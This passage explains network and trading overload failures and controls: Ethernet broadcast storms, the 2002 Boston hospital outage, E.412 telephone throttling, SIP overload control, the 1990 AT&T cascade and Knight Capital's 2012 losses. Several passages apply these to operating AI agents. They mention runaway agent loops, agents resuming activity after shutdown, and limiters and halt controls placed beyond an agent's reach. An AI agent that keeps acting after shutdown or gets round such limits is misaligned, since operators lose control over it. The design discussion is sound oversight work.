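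Both versions leave the cable that closes the loop in place. If a port drops everything, it destroys the looping copies that reach it, but the next ordinary broadcast after it reopens can restart the storm. If it drops only the excess, the storm continues at the permitted rate.

The switch drops genuine broadcasts in both cases, because it can't distinguish them from looping copies. While a port is blocking everything, a computer behind it that broadcasts to find another machine's address gets no answer. If the port drops only the excess, and looping copies outnumber genuine broadcasts by 1,000 to 1, only about a thousandth of the broadcasts it lets through are genuine.

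Storm control can also limit multicasts, which are frames meant for a group of machines, but this can do more damage. The switches in Cisco's guide exempt spanning tree messages but not the route updates that some routers exchange, so a flood of multicast video, for example, could make a switch drop those updates and leave the routers without the routes they need. Cisco's *Understanding How Broadcast Suppression Works* warns that on several older Cisco modules, suppressing multicasts can drop spanning tree messages too and so cause a loop, the fault that the feature is meant to contain.

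A limit can also fail because of the unit it is set in. In *6500 & broadcast-storm control* (2009), an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, one participant reported that the lowest threshold available on a 10-gigabit module was 0.34% of capacity. That is still 34 megabits a second, or tens of thousands of small frames, which was enough to make the switch repeatedly lose contact with neighbouring routers. The threshold was a share of the cable's capacity, but the part that failed was the processor. He added that frames for a single machine would also keep looping if the switch did not know where that machine was, because a switch sends such frames to every port, as it does with broadcasts.

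On the switches in Cisco's guide, storm control is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, it drops the traffic without sending an alert unless configured otherwise. The administrator can have it send an alert or shut down the port, and should probably choose one or the other, because a silent throttle can hide a loop for months.

### Four days at a Boston hospital

In November 2002, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, lost its network repeatedly over four days. Doctors used the network to order drugs and tests and to read the results. *All Systems Down*, Berinato's article in *CIO* magazine, reconstructs the outage.

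Beth Israel merged with Deaconess Hospital in 1996, and staff plugged the Deaconess network into Beth Israel's central switch. In 1998 they connected the imaging network, which carried large medical pictures, to the Deaconess part, and a year later they added a data centre. The core had no routers, so a single Ethernet carried everything. *Spanning tree melt down* (Lyall, 2002) reproduces a statement on the technical cause by John Halamka, chief information officer of CareGroup, the hospital's parent organisation. Some switches were 10 hops from the root of the spanning tree, while the protocol's default settings assume a maximum of seven.

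The default timers allow for seven hops, but a network doesn't fail as soon as it has an eighth. Part of the reason for the limit is that spanning tree messages, unlike ordinary frames, carry an age that rises at each switch. By default, a message expires when its age reaches 20 seconds. If every switch adds one second, a message has about 13 seconds left after seven hops but only about 10 after ten. The root sends a message every two seconds, so a switch ten hops away needs to miss only about five in a row before it treats the root as lost and may open a blocked port. When the network is quiet, that may never happen. In the months before the outage, the hospital had surges that lasted between 15 minutes and two hours and then stopped on their own.

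On Wednesday 13 November a researcher's file-sharing program flooded the network. Berinato puts the amount at several gigabytes, while Halamka later wrote in *The CareGroup Network Outage* (2008) of hundreds of gigabytes going to several collaborators at once. At 1.45 pm Halamka's staff began turning off switches to find the source. This was a mistake, because each change made the remaining switches recalculate the tree, which left them unable to carry traffic, and the whole network stopped. Within 15 minutes the staff had turned everything back on.

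By 9 pm they had identified a spanning tree loop, and they cut spare links to break it. The network recovered and they went home. But it had recovered mainly because most of its users had left for the day, and it began failing again on Thursday morning as the hospital filled up. The staff then spent seven hours trying to put routing between the core and CareGroup's outlying hospitals, without success. Laboratory results that normally took 45 minutes took up to five hours.

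Cisco sent a crisis team that afternoon. The team needed to check 25,000 ports, which was usually done by querying them over the network, but the queries did not get through. Staff found old modems in a closet and connected them to the core switches by telephone line. By 9 pm the team had traced the trouble to the imaging network, 10 hops from the nearest core switch. Cisco flew in a router from California to put between the two, and the team rebuilt the imaging network overnight.

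On Friday at 8 am the network failed again. Two hours later the hospital shut it down and switched to paper for its roughly 450 patients. Some of the younger doctors had to learn to write prescriptions by hand, and runners carried test results to the wards. This also helped the engineers, who could now work without trying to keep the failing network running.

Two more loops turned up on Saturday in parts of the network eight hops out. By that night the team had built a new core from two more routers, and the network came back. A faulty network card and a software bug caused further trouble on Sunday. Halamka refused to declare the crisis over until the network had gone 24 hours without a surge. He waited until noon on Monday, after the morning rush, which was a better test than the one on Wednesday night.

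In *Computer Crash*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Kilbridge (2003) wrote that the emergency room stayed open and that the shutdown came 24 hours into the crisis. Berinato, citing state health department documents, wrote that the emergency room closed for four hours on Thursday, and he placed the shutdown about 44 hours in. Berinato's account seems more reliable because it is more detailed and draws on a public record. According to Halamka, no patients were harmed.

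The routers were the important part of the rebuilding because they divided the network into parts that could fail separately. Touch and Perlman noted that spanning tree, which covers an entire Ethernet, had no way to do this. A loop can still form on either side of a router, but looping frames cannot cross it, so the blast radius shrinks from the whole hospital to one part of it. CareGroup also set up a weekly board to review every network change, and kept modems ready for the next time staff could not use the network to repair it. Halamka came to think that the fastest fix would have been to stop the flood of data and then undo every change his staff had made in trying to repair the network.

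### Clearing what feeds the loop

Which link an operator cuts to stop a loop matters as much as how quickly they cut it. In another troubleshooting guide, Cisco distinguishes links that sustain a loop from links that only spread its traffic. If frames are circulating between switches A, B and D, cutting any link among those three ends the loop, while cutting the link from A to a fourth switch, C, protects C but leaves the loop running. Similarly, if two agents keep prompting each other, disconnecting the other recipients of their messages protects those recipients but doesn't stop the exchange.

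On an Ethernet, cutting the right link is enough to end the storm, because a switch does not keep a broadcast after forwarding it. The circulating copies disappear when they reach the gap. In the ARPANET, the nodes stored the bad updates, and any node could pass them back to a neighbour that had just been cleared. The operators had to either make every node reject the updates or clear every node at once. CenturyLink needed both kinds of remedy. According to its *Final Transport IP and Local Ethernet Network Event Multiple Markets NTM000022104021*, its engineers cleared the invalid packets by installing filters and removing secondary paths between certain nodes. The faulty card they identified as a source had raised no alarm.

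Agents are more like the ARPANET than an Ethernet, because they often keep task lists, notes and unread messages. Restarting one agent clears its working memory, but the agent may then read the same bad instruction from a shared file, much as Exchange's crashed mail program found the same message in its queue. Activity also resumed after a shutdown in OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026. An operator therefore needs a way to make every agent ignore a named task or sender, as the IMPs ignored number 50, and a channel for sending that order that the runaway activity can't fill.

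## How telephone networks throttle calls under overload

Telephone companies can restrict calls to a single number at every exchange in a network while other calls go through as usual. An exchange is a switching centre that connects callers' lines to each other and to other exchanges. Companies need these controls because, past a certain load, additional call attempts reduce the number of calls that get through.

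The standard reference comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In 1988 its telephone committee, the CCITT, adopted a set of recommendations on managing overloaded networks, which make up part of *Telephone Network and ISDN Quality of Service, Network Management and Traffic Engineering* (1989). Recommendation E.412 in that set lists the controls. A later edition of E.412, *Network management controls* (2003), is still in force and covers the same main controls.

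### Why more attempts can mean fewer calls

A call that fails still ties up equipment. To connect a call to another city, the network reserves a circuit (a path that carries one conversation) on each stretch between exchanges, and it may do this before detecting that the number is busy. Suppose a conversation lasts three minutes and a failed attempt holds a circuit for 20 seconds. If nine in ten attempts fail, ten attempts take up six minutes of circuit time, only three of which carry a conversation, so the circuit carries 10 conversations an hour instead of 20.

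Exchanges also run short of processing power. Refusing a call takes less work than connecting one, but still takes some. Suppose an exchange can connect 100 calls a second, and refusing a call takes a fifth as much work as connecting one. At 200 attempts a second it connects only 75, because the 125 refusals use a quarter of its capacity. At 300 attempts it connects 50, and at 500 it connects none.

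People redial when their calls fail. If 90% of attempts fail and 80% of the callers who failed try again, each attempt leads to an average of 0.72 more, so 1,000 people make about 3,570 attempts. If only half the attempts failed, the same people would make about 1,670. Redialing adds more attempts per caller as congestion worsens, so an overload can outlast the surge that started it.

Detours make overload worse. Many networks automatically send a call through a third exchange when the direct circuits are full. This uses idle circuits on a normal day, but a detoured call takes at least two circuits instead of one. Three exchanges with 100 circuits between each pair can carry 300 direct calls, or 150 if every call goes through the third exchange. Each detoured call can also take circuits that two direct calls would have used, and the network then tries to detour those calls too.

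CCITT chose to maximise the number of completed calls. When part of a network is congested, staff should first look for idle circuits elsewhere. If that isn't enough, they should refuse the calls least likely to succeed and favour those that need the fewest circuits.

### The controls in E.412

The classic emergency is a *focused overload*, a surge of calls to one number or place. It can happen after a television programme gives out a phone number, or after an earthquake, when thousands of people ring relatives in the same city.

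E.412 describes two controls for limiting calls during overload. *Code blocking* refuses a set percentage of the calls to a country, an area, an exchange or a single line. *Call gapping* limits how many attempts an exchange lets through to a destination in a given time, for example five a minute. Staff can apply either control to just the number in demand, without affecting calls to other numbers.

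An exchange can identify a destination in trouble by tracking what share of call attempts to it are answered. If the share falls below a threshold, the exchange puts the destination on a *hard-to-reach list*, and other controls then restrict calls to it more heavily. Nobody needs to know the cause, because an engaged line, a cut cable and a failed exchange all lower the share of answered calls. A similar list for agents would record the tools and addresses where most actions fail, and it would probably catch many of the retry loops in Khan's catalogue.

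*Circuit reservation* keeps the last few idle circuits on a route for the calls that make best use of them. In one example in E.412, an exchange refuses all detoured calls when the number of idle circuits falls to a threshold, and also refuses half of the direct calls when it falls to a second, lower threshold. Staff can also make two-way circuits one-way, which helps people in a disaster area call out while limiting incoming calls.

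Congestion inside an exchange develops too quickly for staff to manage by hand, so E.412 describes an *automatic congestion control* system. Each exchange monitors its own performance and declares congestion level 1, or level 2 if the problem is more severe. It puts the level into the control messages that it sends to neighbouring exchanges, and they cut the traffic they send back. The size of the cut depends on a category that staff have chosen for each route. E.412 gives this example, in which the figures are the percentage of calls that the neighbour holds back:

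| Congestion level | Type of call | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detoured | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | Direct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Detoured | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Direct | 0 | 75 | 75 |

Category A never holds back direct calls, while category C holds back every detoured call at the first sign of overload. Staff also choose whether held-back calls are rerouted or fail immediately. Immediate failure is safer when the whole network is busy, because rerouted calls add load elsewhere.

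People should be able to override any automatic control, according to E.412. They should also be able to see which controls are active, whether a person or a machine started each one, and how many calls it affects. The exchange's software should give high priority to the controls and to the terminals staff use to reach them, so that both keep working during congestion. The engineers in Boston and on the ARPANET lacked this access when they needed it.

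Automatic controls can act on bad information, which is a good reason to have an override. E.412 warns that some exchanges can't report their congestion level and may send invalid data in its place. A neighbouring exchange that acted on this data would throttle calls to a healthy one.

### Capping the rate or blocking a percentage

Gapping and percentage blocking can have the same effect when staff first set them, but their effects differ greatly once the number of attempts changes. The table compares gapping at five calls a minute in each exchange with 95% blocking, for 100 exchanges with equal shares of the attempts to call one number.

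| Attempts a minute | Most that gapping lets through | Average that 95% blocking lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 5,000 |

If a number can take 500 calls a minute, blocking 95% of calls is right only when there are 10,000 attempts a minute. Staff would have to keep changing the percentage as people redialled or gave up, and they would usually be late. Call gapping sets a minimum interval between the calls it lets through, so it needs no adjustment and is better for a surge of unknown size.

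*Comparison of Call Gapping and Percent Blocking for Overload Control*, a 1989 Bell Labs study, defines percent blocking as refusing each call with a given probability. It defines call gapping as blocking all calls for a set time, letting the next call through, and then blocking again. The study compares the two methods on nine criteria, seven of which concern robustness. That emphasis seems right, since either method would work well enough if engineers knew the traffic in advance.

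Such a gate refuses calls even when demand is below its nominal rate. With a gap of 12 seconds, an exchange can pass up to five calls a minute. But if four a minute arrive at random times, some come while the gate is closed. After each successful call, the gate stays closed for 12 seconds, and the next caller arrives an average of 15 seconds after it reopens, so the gate passes about 2.2 calls a minute and refuses nearly half.

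Later engineers fixed this for calls made over the Internet, most of which use the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) to set up the connection. Noel and Williams (2015), in *Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Rate Control*, proposed a leaky bucket, which is similar to a token bucket. With the settings they suggest, a sender that has been idle can send five requests at once before the steady rate applies. They preferred a rate cap to a percentage cut in requests because a percentage cut cannot guarantee an upper bound on the load.

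Percentage blocking has advantages too. The standard *Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Overload Control* (Gurbani, Hilt and Schulzrinne, 2014) makes it the compulsory method, with rate caps as an optional addition. With a percentage, an overloaded server only has to measure its own load and can send every neighbour the same figure. *Design Considerations for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Overload Control* (Hilt, Noel and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a server that is 90% busy while its neighbours are already holding back half their requests. To get down to 80%, it raises the share they hold back to 55%. With rate caps, it would have to track every neighbour and divide its capacity among them.

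Throttling by percentage also gives callers an equal chance of getting through. Under gapping at five calls a minute, a caller whose exchange has 10 attempts a minute gets through half the time, while one whose exchange has 1,000 gets through once in 200 tries. Hilt and colleagues think callers should have equal chances, whichever company's network they call from, in a competition where the third caller wins free tickets.

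Fairness matters less for agents, and a rate cap suits them better for another reason that Hilt and colleagues give. A server can check whether a neighbour obeys a rate cap by counting the requests that arrive, but it can't check a percentage reduction because it doesn't know how many requests the neighbour had before the reduction. Similarly, an operator can verify from a mail log that an agent sent no more than ten messages an hour, but can't verify that it sent half as many as it otherwise would have.

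### Refusing calls near their source

CCITT advised refusing calls with little chance of success as close as possible to where they start. For example, if people make 20,000 calls a minute to a number that can answer 500, the last exchange would have to refuse 19,500 calls a minute that had already used circuits to get there. If the 100 exchanges where the calls start refuse them instead, each refuses 195 a minute and the long-distance circuits stay free, so people calling other numbers in the same town can still get through.

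The local exchanges still have to cope with the people dialling. CCITT conceded that no control can prevent slow dial tones if many customers pick up the phone at the same moment.

For SIP, Hilt and colleagues treat refusal by the overloaded server as a last resort, because refusing requests also takes work and so can't prevent a collapse by itself. They also consider refusing requests at the start of their path, but this is complicated because the first server often can't determine which route a request will take. A later server chooses the route, and may choose a different one for the next request. If the first server throttled everything, it would also refuse calls that would never have reached the congested part. Under the standard for SIP overload control, only the server one step before the overloaded one cuts its traffic. If that server becomes overloaded in turn, it signals the servers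 before it to do the same.

Limits at the source have the same weakness as separate buckets for each agent, because the total they allow grows with the number of sources. A hundred exchanges gapped at five calls a minute pass at most 500 calls a minute, but a thousand pass up to 5,000. Staff can allow for this if they know how many exchanges there are, but on the Internet the number of senders changes all the time. If a server has divided its capacity between two senders and a third begins at the same rate, the load is 50% over capacity until the server has lowered everyone's cap. Hilt and colleagues also describe how an attacker could exploit this adjustment by introducing many short-lived senders. The server lowers each genuine sender's cap to make room for them, and most of its capacity then goes unused.

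Per-source limits stop working when there are enough sources. Rosenberg (2008), in *Requirements for Management of Overload in the Session Initiation Protocol*, describes a power cut in Manhattan. When the electricity returns, every Internet phone in the area starts up and registers with the network at once. Each phone may send just one message, so slowing individual phones doesn't help, and the server can only refuse a share of all the messages.

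Sources that stay within their caps can still produce bursts if they send in sync. When a surge begins everywhere at once, all the buckets fill and drain together, so a thousand senders limited to one request every ten seconds might deliver 1,000 requests in one second and none for the next nine. Noel and Williams call this resonance. To counter it, they propose randomising the first interval after a quiet spell to between half and one and a half times its normal length.

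Agents on the same schedule may well act at the same time too. A limit on each agent is still useful because it stops one faulty agent from using up the shared allowance. But the operator also needs a limit on the agents' combined actions at each shared resource, such as the mail server or the payment account.

### How "service unavailable" can spread an overload

SIP requests often travel by a method that doesn't guarantee delivery, so a sender that gets no reply sends the request again, whether the request was lost or the server is just slow. According to Rosenberg, a sender may repeat a request to set up a call as many as seven times before giving up, so overload can multiply the traffic by up to seven when the server can least handle it.

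SIP originally had one remedy for overload, an error reply with the code 503, "Service Unavailable". A sender that receives it should try another server. This works well if only one server is overloaded. Rosenberg considers a load balancer that distributes requests among three servers, all of them overloaded. It tries each in turn, and all three refuse the call. The call fails after generating three requests, or as many as 18 counting repeats. If a server in front of the load balancer can choose between two such load balancers, it may then try the second one, which goes through the same three servers again.

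A 503 reply can also tell the sender how long to wait before trying again. Rosenberg shows how this makes the load swing back and forth between two servers, A and B, that are both just at full capacity:

1. A refuses a request and asks for a pause. The load balancer sends everything to B, which now has twice the load it can handle.
2. B asks for a pause too. The load balancer has nowhere to send calls and refuses them all.
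3. A's pause ends first. All the traffic goes to A, which is soon overloaded and asks for another pause.

The two servers together could have handled almost every call, but the load balancer can only switch a server's traffic fully on or off. The same reply telling a sender to pause works quite well when thousands of small senders use a server, because the server can send it to only some of them.

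The reply is also ambiguous because servers send a 503 for faults unrelated to overload, so a sender can't tell whether trying another server will help. It won't if both servers depend on the same failed database. An agent that gets a vague error from a tool has the same problem. A refusal from a limiter should therefore specify whether and when the agent may retry, and whether other routes count towards the same limit.

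Gurbani and colleagues replaced the on/off switch with graded instructions. A server can attach one to any reply, for instance to cut requests by 20% for the next half second. The instruction expires unless the server renews it, so a lost message can't leave a server without traffic for long. Expiry alone would be dangerous, because a server too overloaded to reply would soon get full traffic again. The standard therefore requires a sender to stop after repeated timeouts, much as Perlman's routers treat silence as a signal to stop. It also recommends occasional tests, preferably further and further apart, to see whether the server has recovered.

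### Refusing whole calls instead of single messages

To set up a SIP call, a server has to pass on at least three messages, and often five or more. Consider a server that copes with overload by discarding one message in five at random. If nobody repeats a lost message, a call that needs three messages succeeds with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

If an overloaded server drops one message in five at random, it completes about half of the calls that need three messages and a third of those that need five. If it instead refused one new call in five and passed every message for the others, it would complete 80% of all calls.

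NICC Standards' *ND1657 SIP Overload Control* (2023), a specification for connections between British networks, requires an overloaded network to let existing calls continue and reject only new ones. Hilt and colleagues add that servers should not discard replies to save work, because some server has already done the work for the request and the sender will ask again if the reply doesn't arrive.

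A server that must refuse some calls can choose which ones. Noel and Williams's leaky bucket can have two limits, so that ordinary requests stop when the bucket reaches half its upper limit and urgent ones, such as emergency calls, continue until it reaches the full limit. But Gurbani and colleagues point out that when most of the calls are emergencies, no priority scheme will get them all through.

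Agent tasks usually have more steps than telephone calls. If a limiter refuses one action in five at random and the agent can't retry, a task of 20 actions has about a 1% chance of finishing. Unfinished tasks may also cause problems, such as a flight booked without a hotel or a database with half its records in a new format. A limiter that protects capacity should therefore check, before a task starts, that the remaining allowance covers all of it.

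This reasoning assumes that work in progress is worth finishing. That is a safe assumption for telephone calls, because people want the calls they are having. But when an agent's task is itself the mistake, it should be stopped immediately, because letting it finish completes the damage. An operator therefore needs two separate controls, one that limits new tasks when the system is busy and one that halts a task midway when an agent seems to be doing harm.

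### The AT&T failure of 15 January 1990

Congestion controls rely on exchanges to report their own condition. In January 1990, those reports and the exchanges' subsequent return to normal operation helped bring down AT&T's US long-distance network.

The network had 114 large switches, and in mid-December AT&T had installed the same new software in all of them. Larry Seese, the company's director of technology development, explained the failure to the trade magazine *Telephony*, whose account reached computer scientists through Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*. BTW Media supplies further details from AT&T's technical statement. Together they give this sequence:

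1. At about 2.30 pm a piece of equipment at the New York switch developed a fault. The switch stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment, and it warned the switches connected to it not to send any.
2. The New York switch came back and began sending out messages to set up calls. In the new software, the first of these told a neighbouring switch that New York was working again, and the neighbour began to update its records.
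3. The update took several seconds. If two call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they could damage the neighbour's data, and the processor that handled its messages shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem.
4. A backup processor took over. It ran the same software, and another pair of messages could shut it down as well, which cut the neighbour off.
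5. The neighbour warned the other switches, reset itself, came back, and sent out call messages of its own. These did to its neighbours what New York's had done to it.

The trouble lasted nine hours, until 11.30 pm. AT&T estimated that about half of the long-distance, international and toll-free calls dialled on its network failed, according to *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990). *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990), published the following day, reports that many of the 114 switches more or less froze. A later university paper, *All Circuits are Busy Now*, puts the number of blocked calls at more than 50 million. BTW Media traces a figure of 50 million to an estimate by the news agency UPI and found no audited total. The number of people affected must have been much smaller, since many would have redialled.

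There was no overload to detect at the start. AT&T reportedly described the day's traffic as lighter than on a normal Monday. Each switch also behaved roughly as a careful designer would want, because it stopped taking calls when something was wrong, notified neighbouring switches, and shut down a processor that had bad data. The fault spread when switches returned to service, so each recovery could spread it again.

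Standard procedures didn't help, but suspending the signalling traffic on backup links finally worked, by reducing the number of messages reaching the processors. Rough arithmetic shows why fewer messages could end the cascade without a fix for the bug. If a recovering switch sends each neighbour five call messages a second, at random times, and the neighbour is vulnerable for four seconds, the neighbour receives 20 messages in that time. Each has about a 5% chance of being followed by another within a hundredth of a second, so on average there is one such dangerous pair. The average number of dangerous pairs falls with the square of the message rate, so at a tenth of the rate it is 0.01 (two messages with a 0.5% chance each).

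For a switch with 50 neighbours, ignoring the backup processors, the amplification ratio drops from about 32 to 0.5, and the cascade dies out. AT&T took most of nine hours to arrive at this remedy. The next day it went back to the old software, and it later reproduced the fault in a laboratory and corrected it. A general throttle on messages between agents would be similarly useful, because operators could use it before they understood what was wrong.

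The old software was slower and safer. A returning switch sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbour double-checked this before accepting it. To react more quickly, the new version treated incoming calls as sufficient proof that the switch was working. This probably saved a few seconds per recovery. A returning switch could instead have sent one call, waited for the neighbour to finish its update, and then increased the traffic gradually. The same gradual approach makes sense when an operator restarts a group of agents with a backlog of messages for each other.

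Duplicate equipment gave little protection because the switches and their backup processors all ran the same code. If AT&T had left the old version on some of the switches for a few more weeks, the cascade could have stopped at those switches. Agents that share a model are also vulnerable to this kind of correlated failure.

AT&T's staff also failed to use some spare capacity. Competing long-distance networks were working, and customers could reach them by dialling an access number, but in the first hours AT&T's operators refused to give those numbers out. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990) reported that the company's chairman, Robert Allen, admitted this had made matters worse. The operators were later told to offer the numbers.

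In June 1991, failures spread through the networks of two regional telephone companies, Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic. That September, the Los Angeles Times article *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reported that the Federal Communications Commission was about to ask telephone companies for safeguards to stop a failure in one part of a network from spreading to the rest.

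## Knight Capital in 2012: valid orders sent by mistake

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because one of its programs spent 45 minutes making trades that nobody had ordered. Every order was well formed and the exchanges accepted them all. No exchange or network ran short of capacity. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled its case against the firm.

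Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The program at fault was a router called SMARS. It took in "parent" orders, such as a request to buy 1,000 shares, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had bought the full amount.

### Old code on the eighth server

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to open a trading programme for retail investors, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg. The failure took nine years to assemble:

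1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each parent order, and stopped sending child orders when the count reached the total.
2. In 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. For the 2012 release, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. "Yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the retail code.
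4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check.
5. On 1 August orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously.

The missing count had served as a budget that limited each order to the number of shares requested. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS.

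SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per parent order, and about 1,500 trades a second overall. The SEC's press release (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the settlement gives it as the number of completed trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

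### The emails and the attempted fix

The first signs came at about 8.01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error in SMARS described as "Power Peg disabled". Other orders with the same flag, meant for pre-market trading, had triggered the error. The system sent 97 of these emails by 9.30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

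When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Several sources fed this account, so staff could not quickly tell which one was responsible. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market.

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting to the previous version is a standard response to a bad release, and AT&T did the same the day after its 1990 failure. But Knight's previous version contained Power Peg, and flagged orders were still coming in, so those seven servers began doing what the eighth was doing. Reverting would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped accepting orders with the flag.

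Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders, even before anyone knew the cause. Knight had no written procedure telling staff when to disconnect it, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute they spent searching for the cause.

### The market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011, with an extension to November for some requirements. It covers any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for itself. The broker's systems must automatically reject an order before it leaves if

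- it would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size is outside a sensible range, or it appears to duplicate another order.

The limits apply to orders sent, whether or not they have led to trades. Some firms had asked to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), because a program can run up a large exposure very quickly. Suppose a program with a $1 million limit sends a $100,000 order every hundredth of a second, and the first confirmation takes half a second to come back. It will have sent $5 million of orders before a count of completed trades rises above zero. The SEC did allow brokers to count open orders at less than full value if a tested model shows that only some of them will lead to trades.

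A broker can divide a customer's limit among several exchanges, but it then has to assume that the customer has used every portion in full. If a $1 million limit is split equally among five exchanges, each gets $200,000, and the broker cannot move an unused portion from one to another. This is wasteful for a customer who trades mainly on one exchange, but it avoids the overspending that Khan reproduced with a shared ledger.

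The financial limits must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limits. SEC staff say in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may not send a bad order and then rush to cancel it, because the exchange might execute it first. Likewise, an agent's limiter should sit where the agent can't change its settings, and it should stop a bad action before it happens rather than try to reverse it.

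### Why the SEC found Knight's controls inadequate

Knight had several controls against erroneous orders, but most of them checked the 212 parent orders before they reached the router, SMARS, and those orders were valid. The error arose inside SMARS, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. A price cap applied to many child orders, but not to those from parent orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 had.

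The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing the limit might have stopped the trading within a second or so. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. The tool also did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already.

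When the rule came in, Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk had mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

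The SEC suggested that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. That is probably true, but a second technician can also miss a server. A check on the orders leaving the router would have limited the loss whatever the cause, so it was the more important omission.

### Message rate and accumulated exposure

Exchanges also limit how fast a firm can send messages. According to the futures industry association FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), these throttles protect capacity. A cap on exposure limits how much money a firm can have at stake, so the same activity can pass one limit and breach the other.

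Suppose a firm has a rate cap of 100 orders a second and an exposure cap of $10 million. A faulty program buys 100 shares at $50, ten times a second. Each order is worth $5,000, so the firm's exposure grows by $50,000 a second while the program uses only a tenth of the rate cap. The exposure cap stops the buying after 200 seconds. With only the rate cap, the firm would hold $135 million of shares after 45 minutes.

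Conversely, a firm that constantly updates its quoted prices may send thousands of messages and hold almost nothing. Markets Media reported doubts that exchanges could tell a runaway algorithm from one that had a lot of orders to send. A message count does little to distinguish the two.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore requires both message limits, as part of its checks on orders, and separate limits on market and credit risk. It also requires a control that counts how many times a trading strategy has been applied. After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Power Peg was trading thousands of times for each parent order, so a control like this could have caught it early.

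An exposure cap resembles a token bucket that refills when the firm closes positions instead of as time passes. Waiting does not restore the allowance, so a slow fault eventually hits the cap too. (The budgets now built for agents usually only run down.)

A cap on net exposure alone would have missed most of the problem. Offsetting Knight's short positions against the shares it owned gives a net exposure of about $350 million. Adding the two gives a gross exposure of $6.65 billion, or 19 times as much. The risks of buying some shares and selling others cancel out only if their prices move together, and Knight's program had not chosen the stocks on that basis.

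### What trading halts do and do not undo

A trading halt stops all trading in a share, or in a whole market, when prices move too far too fast. Some halts last a few seconds, and longer ones, usually called circuit breakers, last several minutes. In many halts, traders can still enter and cancel orders, but the exchange does not match buyers with sellers until trading resumes. The pause gives people time to spot an error and new buyers or sellers time to arrive.

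Trading halts helped somewhat on 1 August. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said in a statement published by the law firm CMS (2012) that recently adopted circuit breakers had stopped trading in individual stocks with large price swings. But a halt leaves the faulty program running, and is triggered only by harm that moves prices. Of 154 stocks, the SEC identified 37 whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half the trades.

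A halt also does not reverse completed trades. Exchanges have separate rules for cancelling obvious errors, which are deliberately narrow because the people on the other side may already have acted on their trades. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, where the price was at least 30% away from the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012).

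Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have reduced the number of mistaken trades it had to unwind, but the SEC refused. "We would have liked to see more flexibility," its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said in an Associated Press report carried by Lincoln Daily News (2012). Within a week Knight had to raise $400 million from investors at about $1.50 a share. Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that without this money, the crisis following the loss would have threatened its ability to keep operating.

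### When a hard limit leaves a hedge half done

After Knight, the SEC pushed for "kill switches" that cut a firm off from trading. Industry experts warned that these could backfire, as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*. A hard limit can do harm by stopping a firm halfway through a hedge, a pair of trades in which each offsets the risk of the other.

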